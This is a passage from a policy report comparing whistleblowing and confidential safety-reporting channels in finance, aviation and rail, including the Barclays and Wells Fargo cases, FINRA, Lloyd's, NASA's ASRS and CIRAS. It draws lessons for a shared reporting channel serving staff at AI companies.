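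The FCA can also examine a firm's channel directly. Its *Information on Whistleblowing* (2022) lists desk reviews of a firm's procedures, visits, required actions for a particular senior manager, reviews by outside experts, and enforcement. In one review of banks' arrangements, the FCA found a suitably senior and independent champion at every firm, but some of the annual reports contained little information or analysis, most noticeably at firms with few cases, according to Mondaq's *What can other sectors learn from the Financial Conduct Authority's recent review*. A low number of cases may mean that little is wrong or that staff don't trust the channel, and a report with little analysis won't help the board tell which.

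Ana could also go straight to the FCA. UK branches of foreign banks must say in their employee handbooks that staff may report to the regulators first, or to the regulators and the bank at the same time. The FCA warns that evidence of harm to a whistleblower could call into question whether the firm or the managers involved are fit to work in finance.

### Barclays and the anonymous letters

On 21 June 2016 a Barclays board member received a letter signed "John Q. Public". The writer, who claimed to represent a long-term shareholder, raised concerns about an executive whom chief executive Jes Staley had brought to the bank, and about how Staley had dealt with those concerns at a previous employer. Three days later a second letter, purportedly from a group of employees, reached a New York office with similar claims.

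The compliance department opened a whistleblowing case, but the first letter also circulated among senior managers. Staley had a copy by 23 June and believed a former colleague outside Barclays had written it out of malice. On 28 June he asked the bank's security department to find the author. Senior colleagues, including the head of compliance, told him the next day not to, and he stopped.

On 8 July compliance updated Staley on the case. According to the FCA, he heard that the allegations seemed unsubstantiated, wrongly concluded that the letter no longer counted as whistleblowing, and did not check. Three days later he told security that he had clearance and restarted the search. *NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant* (Hamblin, 2019) retells the New York regulator's account, which is more critical of Staley. In that account, the head of the whistleblowing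 team had just told him that both letters were a whistleblowing matter and urged him not to look for the authors, but nobody in compliance wrote the advice down.

A Barclays analyst in the United States then told a federal postal inspector that the letter was a threat to the bank and involved potential crime, and the inspector helped. By 27 July the bank knew when and where the sender had bought the postage, and what it had cost. Security also tried and failed to get video footage of the purchase, and never identified the author.

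The board learned of this in early 2017 after an employee raised concerns about the whistleblowing programme, according to The District Sentinel. Barclays then investigated the matter, which no inspection had uncovered, and reported it to the regulators.

In May 2018 the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, fined Staley a combined £642,430. Each regulator set its penalty at 10% of his relevant annual income of about £4.6 million, then took off 30% because he settled early. The Bank of England noted that this was their first case under the Senior Managers Regime, which holds named executives personally responsible. Barclays also cut his bonus by £500,000, according to the BBC's *Barclays fined $15m for whistleblowing breach*, but he kept his job.

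The regulators based the fine on a general duty to act with due skill, care and diligence, not on the whistleblowing rules. Barclays' policy at the time applied only to employees, and the rule extending protection to "any person" took effect on 7 September 2016, as the FCA explained, a month after the search ended. Executives at AI companies owe no regulator a comparable duty of skill, care and diligence.

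The UK regulators did not fine Barclays, but they required it to report every year on any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower, and its whistleblowers' champions had to vouch personally for the system, according to KYC360's *New lessons from the Barclays whistleblowing case*. Under the PRA's notice, the requirements lasted until the third annual report. In December 2018 New York's Department of Financial Services fined the bank $15 million but did not fine Staley. The department also took on oversight of the bank's whistleblowing function, according to Bloomberg Law's *Barclays Fined by New York After CEO Tried to Find Whistleblower* (2018). Hamblin reports that Barclays had exempted its most senior managers and board members from its annual whistleblowing training.

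Barclays had a specialist team and a policy against identifying reporters unless their claims were false and malicious. Senior staff gave the chief executive the right advice, but they all worked for him, and his office could send the envelope to security. If an outside body had kept the letter and passed on only the allegations, the bank could not have traced the postage, though the details of the complaint might still have identified the author.

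### Wells Fargo and the ethics line

At Wells Fargo, the danger came from ordinary managers. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to two federal agencies and the city of Los Angeles. Its staff, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened as many as two million accounts that customers may not have authorised.

Wells Fargo had an ethics line, and staff had used it. That month several former employees told CNNMoney that the bank had dismissed them after they reported the practice. One of them, Bill Bado, had called the line and emailed human resources in September 2013. The bank dismissed him eight days after the email, citing lateness.

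The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that investigates retaliation complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley, later found in favor of two Wells Fargo managers. In April 2017 it ordered the bank to reinstate a manager in the Los Angeles area and pay him about $5.4 million. He had reported suspected fraud by two bankers to his superiors and the ethics line, and lost his job in 2010. In July 2017 it ordered the bank to reinstate a branch manager dismissed in 2011 and pay her $577,500. Both orders came about six years or more after the managers lost their jobs, and Wells Fargo disputed both findings and said it would seek full hearings.

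The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had also seen warning signs. Its 2017 review of its own conduct found that in January 2010 its examiners had known of about 700 whistleblower complaints at Wells Fargo about employees gaming the bonus scheme. When they asked the head of the retail bank about the number, she said that the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which the bank then investigated. The examiners did not test that answer.

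Her explanation could have been right, because a healthy company may well receive many complaints. But the examiners needed to read a sample of the reports and see what the bank had done about them. An outside body receiving reports through a shared AI channel would need to make the same checks. It could also accept a reassuring answer too easily, especially if it had no right to see the company's records.

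### How well the channels work

Research on ordinary companies gives some support to the idea that many reports can be a good sign. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, obtained records of more than 1.2 million internal reports at listed US companies from NAVEX Global, a large hotline provider. An increase of one standard deviation in staff use of the system, a typical gap between companies, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over the next three years.

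The study can't show that the reports prevented lawsuits, because managers who listen to staff may both receive more reports and break fewer laws. All the companies had a hotline, so the figures are weak evidence about the effect of installing one. Still, they make it hard to treat a low number of reports as proof of good conduct.

For *Paper versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes contacted the hotlines of nearly 250 companies with inquiries about four kinds of alleged misconduct. About a fifth of the companies had some obstacle that would hinder reporting. His method tests whether hotlines are accessible and responsive, but not whether a company would investigate a real complaint properly or protect the person who made it. Outsiders could repeat the test on any AI company whose hotline accepts calls from the public.

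Regulators publish more about the results of their own channels. The FCA received 1,375 new reports in the year to March 2026, 22% more than in the year before, according to its *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26*. The FCA interprets the rise as a sign of continued trust, but more misconduct or less faith in firms' own channels could also explain it. Its *Whistleblowing quarterly data 2026 Q2* (2026) records another 333 reports, containing 886 allegations, between April and June.

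Few of these reports lead to significant action, which can mean enforcement, an outside expert's review, or limits on what a firm or person may do. The FCA closed 282 reports in the last quarter of 2025 and took significant action in nine of them, or 3%, according to FX News Group's *FCA receives 281 new whistleblowing reports in Q4 2025*. In the next quarter, it did so in 9% of 265 closed reports, according to Financial Institutions News' *FCA publishes latest whistleblowing data*. The FCA took lesser action in some other cases, and some reports surely had no substance, so these percentages don't measure how often it makes the wrong decision.

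Nearly 70% of the people who reported to the FCA in early 2026 gave their names. People may therefore often be willing to identify themselves to a public authority with real powers, although the figure doesn't include those too frightened to report at all. The FCA warns in its *Whistleblowing quarterly data 2026 Q1* that financial services law may limit what it can share with reporters about its work, so even those who give their names aren't guaranteed much of an answer.

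When a person's original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC must award that person 10% to 30% of the sum, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). In the year to September 2025, the agency received about 27,000 tips and awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, according to Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) lists awards of more than $255 million to 47 people the year before.

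The SEC's whistleblower award total for 2025 was the lowest since 2017, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. The same article reports that the agency rejected all 24 claims in the first quarter of the 2026 fiscal year. By August, the 2026 total was slightly ahead of 2025's, but the average award was at a record low (Wang, 2026, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*). A few large cases can swing these totals, so one poor year is weak evidence of the quality of the tips.

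An award of that size could make up for lost equity, but whistleblowers receive one only as a share of the sanctions from a successful securities enforcement case. Ana could hope for an award only if her company had misled investors about its testing, not if it had merely ignored its own checklist. The retaliation ban in the same statute, the Dodd-Frank Act, mainly protects people who report to the SEC itself.

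### Without a supervisor

After the Barclays fine, New York's financial regulator issued guidance on whistleblowing to all the institutions it regulates. Mayer Brown's *Consumer Finance Monthly Breakfast Briefing* (2019) lists the guidance's ten elements, including clear reporting channels, protection of anonymity, procedures for conflicts of interest, trained investigators and support from senior management. An AI company could adopt all ten without waiting for a regulator, and California's SB 53 already requires the largest developers to give staff an anonymous internal reporting process. A firm can also act faster than any regulator.

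It is much harder for a firm to penalize its own chief executive. Barclays cut Staley's bonus, but the regulators fined him more than that and could also require yearly proof that nobody was trying to identify whistleblowers. Bank staff can also report through an outside channel that their employer can't close, and their managers know that a regulator may judge them unfit to work in the industry.

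No authority has all of these powers over frontier developers. The New York Attorney General and the EU AI Office can act on breaches of particular laws, but neither approves the people who run the companies. New York's RAISE Act puts an office to oversee large developers inside the department that fined Barclays, but that office won't license developers the way banks are licensed.

An industry body could copy some of what the regulators do by writing it into a membership contract. Companies could promise to tell the body about every attempt to identify a reporter and every retaliation case they lose. They could also put the British wording on protected disclosures into their exit agreements and have a named director vouch for the channel each year. But a body funded by its members' fees would struggle to fine one of their chief executives, as the FCA fined Staley for trying to identify a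 whistleblower.

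## Channels shared by a whole financial market: FINRA and Lloyd's of London

Two financial markets have a body that takes concerns from the staff of every competing firm. In the United States, brokerages pay for the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which accepts tips about any of them. Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, opened a helpline in 2019 for everyone who works in the market. FINRA can make a brokerage hand over records after a tip. The Lloyd's helpline only advises the caller, although Lloyd's itself can fine the firms in its market.

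### A regulator that brokers pay for

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation. It took its present form in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It supervises more than 3,200 brokerages, according to InvestmentNews. Most of its money comes from fees on the industry.

FINRA's authority rests on the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which Congress amended in 1938 so that brokers' associations could register with the SEC and police their own members. A brokerage that deals with the public generally has to belong to such an association, which in practice means FINRA. A firm therefore can't resign to avoid FINRA's questions unless it is willing to give up that business.

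The SEC supervises FINRA by approving most of its rules, inspecting its work and hearing appeals from the firms and people FINRA punishes. FINRA's board has more members from outside the industry than from inside it. These arrangements partly answer the objection that accused firms would fund a shared body and choose its leaders. The AI standards authority now being planned is modeled on FINRA.

Under its Rule 8210, FINRA can demand documents and testimony from member firms and the people who work for them. Anyone who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry. FINRA has no such power over outsiders, so it can't force a brokerage's software supplier to answer.

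### How FINRA handles a tip

Suppose Ana works at a brokerage whose software recommends investments. Her team changed the software after its last test, and she thinks the new version will push retired customers into risky products. She can report this before anyone loses money, because FINRA uses *File a Tip* to ask for reports of violations that people believe "may be about to occur", as well as past and present ones. FINRA accepts anonymous tips but warns that they may be less useful if it can't ask the sender questions. It keeps named tips confidential as far as it can, but doesn't guarantee that the sender's name will stay secret during an investigation or prosecution.

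Urgent tips have had a faster route since 2009, when FINRA set up an Office of the Whistleblower. FINRA's interim chief executive, Stephen Luparello, said recent scandals had shown that regulators need to recognise and act on what whistleblowers offer them. According to FINRA, senior staff assess high-risk tips, speed up the response to those that deserve investigation, and send matters outside FINRA's jurisdiction to the right agency. A separate unit sorted routine investor complaints, which then numbered between 4,500 and 6,000 a year, and forwarded those that appeared to have merit to a district office or a department such as enforcement.

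By 2020 the whistleblower office shared a department with the teams that look for market fraud, money laundering and cybercrime. In FINRA's *Introducing Greg Ruppert and the National Cause and Financial Crimes Detection Programs* (2020), the department's head, a former FBI agent, said he hoped the arrangement would stop information from getting stuck in one team. A complaint about one broker may look minor until someone compares it with trading data. An AI body that received only staff reports would have much less to compare them with. The web address FINRA gave the office in 2009 now opens the general tip page, so outsiders cannot easily tell how separate the fast route still is.

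FINRA reviews more than tips. One of its officials said that about 25,000 matters a year reached its main investigative programme and about 8,000 went on to the next stage (ThinkAdvisor, *Form U5 a Top Trigger of FINRA Investigations*, 2021). The largest source was the forms that brokerages must file when they register a broker or when one leaves. If a brokerage writes vaguely that someone violated firm procedures, FINRA is likely to call and ask what happened. It can therefore learn of some problems that no employee has dared to report.

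The same forms could hurt a reporter. A firm that dismisses someone must give enough detail for FINRA or a future employer to work out what happened. If Ana's brokerage dismissed her after a tip and cited a breach of procedure, the next brokerage she applied to could read that. A shared body that keeps records on individuals may spread one employer's retaliation across an industry.

FINRA can fine, suspend or otherwise sanction violators, and can expel a firm or bar a person for life. It credits some of its most significant cases to investor complaints or to anonymous and insider tips. In 2002 Credit Suisse First Boston paid $50 million each to FINRA's predecessor and the SEC to settle charges that it had taken part of customers' profits in return for sought-after new shares. In 2005 Waddell & Reed paid a $5 million fine and $11 million in restitution over how it switched customers between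 annuities. FINRA didn't say which of these cases began with an insider, so we can't tell from them how much staff tips achieved on their own.

### What a tip to FINRA does not bring

FINRA does not pay awards to whistleblowers. Fox Rothschild's *Whistleblower Tips Continue to Rise in 2014* (2014), a law firm's report of a conference, gives this as the reason FINRA received only about 1,000 whistleblower tips a year and made 200 to 300 referrals. The SEC, which does pay awards, received 3,620 tips in 2014. Money is probably not the whole reason for the difference, because the SEC oversees a much larger area, including listed companies of every kind.

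The gap may have grown since then. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 (Arnold & Porter, 2024), but two people sent more than 14,000 of them (Swindler, *Trendlines at the CFTC and SEC Whistleblower Programs*), leaving fewer than 11,000 from everyone else. FINRA doesn't appear to publish a recent count.

Someone who tips only FINRA also lacks the Dodd-Frank Act's protection from retaliation. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty* in 2018 that a person must report to the SEC to qualify, as Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* explains. The SEC has since written that condition into its rules, which Cooley's *SEC Whistleblower Incentives and Protections* reproduces. Ana would therefore be wise to report to the SEC too, before her employer could punish her.

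### The 120-day rule

A whistleblower who goes to FINRA first can still qualify for an SEC award. The SEC rewards original information, which normally means facts it has not already learned from someone else, so a person who reports second may get nothing. But under eCFR's *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions*, if someone reports to a self-regulatory organisation and sends the same information to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the information as if it had arrived on the day of the first report. The rule also covers a first report to Congress, another federal authority, or a state attorney general, or through an employer's own compliance procedure.

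Suppose Ana sends her tip to FINRA on 4 January 2027, and a colleague reports the same facts to the SEC on 1 February. Ana has until 4 May, the 120th day, to file with the SEC. If she files by then, the SEC treats her information as dating from 4 January, before her colleague's. If she files on 10 May, her information dates from 10 May, when the SEC has already had the facts for three months. She would then get credit only for anything she materially added, unless the SEC had also received her original tip from FINRA. She would also have to prove the date of that tip, which would be harder if she had sent it anonymously.

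If FINRA's examiners question Ana about the software before she has told anyone, her answer is not voluntary under the rule and can't earn an award, even if no law forced her to reply. But if she has already volunteered the facts to FINRA, a later question from the SEC doesn't disqualify her.

Staff whose main job is compliance or internal audit generally can't claim an award for what they learn through that job. They can claim one if they first tell a supervisor or a senior officer, such as the chief compliance officer, and then wait 120 days. They don't have to wait if they reasonably believe that the firm is about to do substantial financial harm to itself or its investors, or is obstructing an investigation.

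If the SEC grants an award, money collected in a related FINRA action may count towards it, under conditions described in the SEC's notice of rule changes (SEC, 2022). FINRA's lack of an award programme therefore matters less when a case is serious enough for the SEC to bring its own action.

An engineer who told an AI trade association about misleading statements to investors could not assume that the 120-day rule covered her, because the self-regulatory organisations in the rule are bodies such as stock exchanges, clearing agencies and registered securities associations. She might argue that her employer had adopted the shared channel as its own compliance procedure, but nobody seems to have tested that argument.

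### The Lloyd's helpline

Lloyd's is a marketplace of more than a hundred syndicates, which are groups of investors that take on insurance risk. Firms called managing agents run the syndicates and compete for the business that brokers bring in. A central body, the Corporation of Lloyd's, supervises the market, and a Council governs both.

In March 2019 Bloomberg Businessweek published an investigation into sexual harassment in the Lloyd's market. Eighteen women described incidents ranging from lewd comments to sexual assault, according to Insurance Times. Canadian HR Reporter's *The stats and levels of complaint are higher than I would have* reports that a few had complained to their employers' human resources departments, which usually talked them out of going further by warning that it would hurt their careers. Women in that position had good reason to want a channel outside their own firms.

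Lloyd's announced a plan on 26 March 2019 with the support of the managing agents' and brokers' trade associations. Intelligent Insurer's *Lloyd's to tackle 'distressing' sexual harassment claims with possible lifetime bans* (2019) reported the next day that the plan included an independently managed, confidential access point for reporting inappropriate behaviour. Insurance Times added that the access point would serve the whole market.

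The service that opened by 11 April was a support line. Care First, a specialist contractor, answered calls day and night, and the Lloyd's market paid for it. Anyone who worked in the market could call, including contractors and suppliers, according to *Bullying and Harassment support line is now up and running*, from Lloyd's. Gangcuangco's launch story, *Lloyd's bullying & harassment support line comes to life*, still listed the reporting point as a separate item, but it isn't clear whether the reporting point ever opened.

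Lloyd's now calls the service the AdviceLine and says it is not a reporting line. Lloyd's *Speak up* directs anyone who wants to make a report to their own organisation's channels. A caller can speak to a counsellor, who first suggests ways to raise the matter with the person responsible, if that is safe, and then helps the caller prepare to approach a manager or human resources. Callers can also ask an information specialist about employment law and how to file a grievance. If a woman's human resources department had already told her to drop a complaint, the AdviceLine could help her try again, but she would be complaining to the same department.

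The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), the managing agents' trade association, offered something closer to a reporting channel. Its board included 16 chief executives, and in September 2019 it pledged to tackle sexual misconduct through a "CEO reporting network", according to the LMA. If the name is accurate, reports went to the people who ran the firms. That might bring quick action against a junior underwriter, but few people would use it to complain about a chief executive. The LMA doesn't seem to have published any results.

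Lloyd's also does not seem to have said how many people have called the AdviceLine. Its reviews of its culture programme for 2019 and 2020 give no figure.

### What the surveys found

Lloyd's has published much more about its staff surveys. The Banking Standards Board ran the first in May and June 2019. Saville's *Lloyd's of London* reports that it went to 45,000 people, and Lloyd's counted 6,003 participants, a response rate of about 13%. Eight per cent of participants had suffered or seen sexual harassment in the previous year. According to Lloyd's (2019), 22% had seen people in their organisation turn a blind eye to inappropriate behaviour, and 38% didn't know whom to tell about a concern in the market.

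Later surveys drew more responses. In 2022, 9,508 people answered, or 35% of the workforce, according to the Lloyd's *2022 Culture Dashboard* (2022). The table shows the published answers on speaking up. A dash means Lloyd's gave no comparable figure in its published summary.

| Survey | Responses | Comfortable raising a concern in the Lloyd's market | Comfortable raising a concern in their own organisation | Felt listened to, among those who raised one |
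|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6,003 | 45% | 53% of ethnic-minority staff, 71% of others | 41% |
| 2020 | 6,171 | 50% | – | 57% |
| 2022 | 9,508 | – | 78% | 53% |
| 2024 | Over 13,000 | – | 80% | 62% |
| 2025 | – | – | 82% | – |

The 45% and 82% figures come from different questions, so they should not be read as a rise. The breakdown by Lloyd's (2020) shows that in 2019 people were already much more comfortable raising a concern inside their own organisation than in the wider market. The scandal had been about employers who ignored complaints, and the helpline had been open for a month or two. Perhaps most respondents knew their own managers and trusted them well enough, but had only a vague idea of what raising a concern in "the market" would involve.

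That vagueness has lasted. In the 2025 survey, 65% of respondents said they knew how to raise concerns in the Lloyd's market (Lloyd's, 2026). The 2019 survey used different wording, and 38% said they didn't know whom to tell, but in both years roughly a third of respondents seem not to have known clearly where to go. By 2025 the helpline had been open for six years, and Lloyd's had run a campaign to promote speaking up.

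More people in the Lloyd's market now feel listened to when they speak up. The share rose by 16 points between 2019 and 2020, although Lloyd's (2021) cautioned that remote working during the pandemic had affected the 2020 results in ways that were hard to measure. It slipped in 2022 and then reached 62%, according to the *2024 Culture Dashboard* (Lloyd's, 2024). The answers cover concerns raised by any route, and Lloyd's had also introduced training and tougher sanctions, so they are weak evidence about the helpline itself.

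### Sanctions at Lloyd's, and its own hotline

Under the 2019 plan, if an investigation found that someone had a case to answer, they would face penalties from both Lloyd's and their employer, including a ban from the Lloyd's building, potentially for life (Lloyd's, 2019).

In March 2022 Lloyd's fined Atrium Underwriters, a managing agent, £1.05 million, the largest fine it had imposed until then, and charged the firm more than £500,000 in costs. Managers at Atrium had known that an employee was bullying a junior colleague and had failed to deal with it over several years. The firm had also tolerated an annual "boys' night out", at which senior staff drank heavily and made sexual comments about female colleagues. No public account seems to link the case to a call to the helpline. The fine shows that a market body can punish a member for how it treats its staff, which the helpline's counsellors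 cannot do.

Lloyd's has been less reliable in handling reports from the Corporation's own employees. The telephone hotline, their only way to report anonymously, did not work from 1 October 2017 until 15 February 2019. Lloyd's had outsourced the line and failed to make a new agreement when the contract ended, according to Personnel Today. A monthly test call would have revealed the problem within weeks. Lloyd's reported the failure to the regulators itself. It had also missed an annual whistleblowing report, and the PRA stepped up its monitoring, according to Insurance Journal (2019).

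In a second failure, some whistleblowing reports made in November 2023 never reached the Council, and Lloyd's discovered this only in October 2025. In July 2026 the Council concluded that John Neal, the chief executive who had launched the 2019 plan, had failed to ensure the reports were handled properly (Lloyd's, 2026). Lloyd's won't reveal the allegations, to protect the people who made them.

Neither failure involved the market-wide helpline. But an organization that runs a shared channel needs a separate place for complaints about its own staff and executives. The PRA and the FCA oversaw Lloyd's, whereas an AI trade association might have no one overseeing it.

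### The Dutch bankers' tribunal

The Dutch banks' trade association set up a shared foundation to discipline individual staff, Stichting Tuchtrecht Banken, in 2015, when an oath became compulsory for bank employees. Anyone, including a customer or colleague, can report an employee for breaking the code of conduct that goes with the oath. The foundation investigates and can take the case to a disciplinary committee, which can reprimand the employee, impose a fine of up to €25,000 or ban them from Dutch banking for up to three years. Many cases begin when a bank reports one of its own staff, for instance for looking through customers' accounts without a reason.

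The foundation cannot punish a bank, so if Ana's team at a Dutch bank had skipped a test because management set an impossible deadline, she would have to accuse a named person. It would be easier to accuse the colleague who signed the checklist than the executive who chose the date. A tribunal of this kind could deter engineers from signing off tests they had not run, but it might also make them slower to admit a mistake.

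### Compared with a firm's own hotline

FINRA's investigators have an independence that the Barclays whistleblowing team lacked. No brokerage's chief executive can ask them for the envelope a complaint came in or decide their next promotion. They also don't rely on a firm's goodwill to see its records, whereas an industry body without legal powers would have to get the same access by contract. A firm's own investigators can open its files sooner and usually understand them better, but management can cut off their access.

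The single-firm channel may be better at follow-up. Large British banks must give reporters feedback where feasible, but FINRA's tip page includes no promise of feedback, so Ana might never learn whether anyone had tested the software. People can call the Lloyd's AdviceLine as often as they like, though nobody there will have questioned their employer between calls.

It is not known whether staff use a shared channel because they distrust their employer. FINRA's published figures don't separate people who had already complained inside their firm from people who never tried. At Lloyd's, Care First's counsellors could ask callers whether they had already been to human resources, and Lloyd's could publish the total without identifying anyone.

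## Confidential safety reporting in rail and aviation

Pilots in the United States have had a shared reporting channel since 1976, and railway workers in Britain have had one since 1996. Neither channel has the power to punish anyone. NASA runs the American one, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and the aviation regulator pays most of the cost. The British one, CIRAS, takes workers' concerns to the companies that fund it and brings back their answers.

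### The crash behind the American system

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in bad weather. They descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

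The United pilots had reported their mistake to a new internal programme, and the airline had warned its other pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper defending confidential reporting, presents this as the main weakness of a single-firm channel, because other firms learn nothing even when the channel works. The paper adds that fear of liability can distort an internal investigation, and that a company may suppress information that would embarrass it or help a competitor.

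The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), may have had a warning too. In *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview published by the pilots' association AOPA, former ASRS director Linda Connell, who led the program until 2018, says United had told the FAA about the confusion, but the agency "didn't know what to do with the information".

In May 1975, the FAA opened its own reporting scheme, promising not to use what people reported against them and offering a limited waiver of discipline. According to Connell, the scheme received no reports in its first six months. William Reynard, a former director of ASRS, explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people hesitate to describe their own errors to an authority that can punish them. The FAA could suspend the certificate a pilot needs to fly.

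The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, told the FAA that it could not receive the reports itself, and suggested NASA. NASA wanted the reports for its own research on human error in flight, and it had no power over pilots or airlines. ASRS opened on 15 April 1976. The rule that protects reporters names NASA instead of referring only to a "third party". Connell thinks this helped to build trust, presumably because the FAA could not quietly give the job to someone pilots trusted less.

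NASA also set up an advisory committee with members from across the aviation community. The committee helped design the system, and NASA shows proposed changes to the committee before they take effect. NASA credits the members with persuading their unions and colleagues to use ASRS.

### From the form to the public database

Suppose a pilot almost steers onto closed airport pavement because the painted X marking it is hard to see in the rain. She fills in a form, online or on paper. The top part, called the identification strip, holds her name and address.

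Staff stamp the form with the date and time. As of 2023, two analysts read it within five working days and decide how urgent it is, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are mostly experienced pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics.

An analyst may then phone the pilot to ask what she saw. This is possible because the reports are confidential, not anonymous. But the analyst can't phone the airport or airline to check her story. Reynard says the system's mandate forbids it, and ASRS couldn't afford to investigate anyway.

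Staff then de-identify the report. They return the identification strip to the pilot and delete her name, her address and the time stamp from their own records. They also replace the names of people, companies and aircraft with substitutes, and often change an airport's name to "ZZZ".

Analysts use standard terms to code what happened and why in the reports that deserve closer study, and they combine reports about the same event into one record. A colleague checks the coding before the record enters a public database. Staff then destroy the paper and electronic versions of the original report.

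If the report describes a hazard that someone should fix soon, ASRS sends a de-identified alert to whoever has authority over the problem, without waiting for this process to finish. ASRS cannot order them to make a change. In 2023, it sent an alert about markings at Los Angeles airport, and the airport replied that it would enlarge the painted X and move it nearer the runway's edge.

Very few reports reach the public database. In 2018, AOPA put the share at about 7%.

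The OpenAI dismissals showed that reporters need a record they can keep, and the returned strip provides one. The pilot has dated proof that she reported, while NASA no longer has anything that names her. An AI reporting body could give Ana a similar receipt, although she would have to keep it where her employer couldn't find it.

### The penalty waiver

The FAA protects people who report to NASA in two ways. It may not use their reports in enforcement cases, a restriction that a 1979 regulation made binding. It also may not ask NASA who they are, and NASA may not reveal their identities to the FAA.

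The second protection covers a pilot whose violation the FAA discovers in some other way, for instance from radar. The agency can still record that she broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if she meets four conditions:

1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct that shows she is unqualified or incompetent.
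3. The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.
4. She can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

Suppose a pilot flew at the wrong altitude on 2 March 2026 and knew it at once. She keeps her certificate if she reported the error by 12 March and can produce the identification strip from her report. She loses the waiver of penalty if she waited until 20 March, if she left the assigned altitude on purpose, or if the FAA had found her in violation in 2023.

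NASA does not protect reports of crimes and accidents. Under the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an older version of the policy, it passes these reports on with the names still attached. Reports of crimes go to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. Reynard says that ASRS tells reporters when it has passed their reports on.

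The FAA narrowed the original waiver of penalties in July 1979 after a long dispute. Reynard thinks the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system. He also argues that a system could succeed without any waiver, but not without the promise to keep reports out of enforcement cases.

Neither protection binds an employer. The waiver covers only the FAA's own fines and suspensions, so it doesn't help a pilot whose airline works out that she complained. This gap matters more in AI, where staff mainly fear retaliation from their employers.

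### What fifty years of reports have achieved

By April 2026, ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports. NASA says the system now generally gets over 10,000 a month, though it got 8,846 in February 2026. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the February reports, flight attendants 1,302, air traffic controllers 266 and mechanics 260.

AOPA reported in 2018 that ASRS had never breached a reporter's confidentiality. This is the system's own claim, and it wouldn't cover cases where a colleague recognised the reporter from the story. Even so, the record is impressive after more than a million reports. Destroying the original reports has probably helped, because the names can't be leaked afterwards.

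NASA credits ASRS with considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activity during critical parts of a flight. In another case, according to Connell, pilots flying over the California desert reported blinding glare from the mirrors of a solar power plant. ASRS issued an alert, and the notifications also reached the state's energy commission. The operators eventually repositioned the mirrors, and complaints fell. Reynard believed the system had saved lives, but admitted that nobody can document an accident that did not happen.

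ASRS now issues far fewer alerts per report than it did at first. In its first three months, it received 1,464 reports and issued 130 alerts, or one for every 11 reports (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, 1976). In February 2026, it issued 36 alerts, or one for every 246 reports. The FAA and others responded to 108 of the first 130 alerts and were taking action on 70.

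This doesn't necessarily mean that analysts now miss more. Connell said that about 42% of reports had nothing to do with rule-breaking, so most do involve a possible violation, and many of the people who file those may only want the waiver. But she also said the budget had been flat since 1997. In 2017, a staff of 28, some of them part-time, handled 94,302 reports, or more than 3,300 each. An AI channel would probably get few enough reports to study every one.

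A crash in 2026 raised the question of what happens after people report a hazard. On 22 March, a regional jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire engine that air traffic control had cleared to cross the runway. Both pilots died, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Collision at LaGuardia Airport Spotlights Longstanding Concerns Over Runway Safety* (2026). CNN then found at least a dozen ASRS reports about LaGuardia from the previous two years, according to CP24's *Please do something* (2026). The headline quotes a captain who had reported a close call with another aircraft the summer before and blamed the controllers' poor guidance. CBS News' *Pilots at LaGuardia have complained about close calls*, based on dozens of reports from three decades, adds that pilots had complained of close calls with ground vehicles.

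We can't tell from these reports whether anyone could have prevented the collision. A crowded airport will always attract complaints, and the captain's close call didn't involve a vehicle. But his plea shows how a reporter may feel about a system that can only pass on warnings. He would also have had trouble finding out what happened to his report, because ASRS can take months to publish one.

### CIRAS on the British railway

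CIRAS began in 1996 so that railway workers could report health and safety concerns in complete confidence. It now covers bus, tram and metro operators too. CIRAS reports having around 2,000 members on a page about its first 25 years. It appears to be a subsidiary of the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), the rail industry's safety body, and to be funded by its members' fees. An AI trade association could set up something like CIRAS much more easily than something like ASRS, which needed two federal agencies.

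A worker who contacts CIRAS explains the concern to its staff in an interview. The staff write a report that leaves out anything likely to identify the worker, then send it to the company responsible. CIRAS passes the company's response to the worker.

That last step is the main difference between CIRAS and ASRS. NASA thanks a pilot within days and returns her strip, but it doesn't normally get her an answer about the hazard she described. CIRAS does, so it comes closer to passing the fourth test of a credible channel, which is whether the reporter sees something done.

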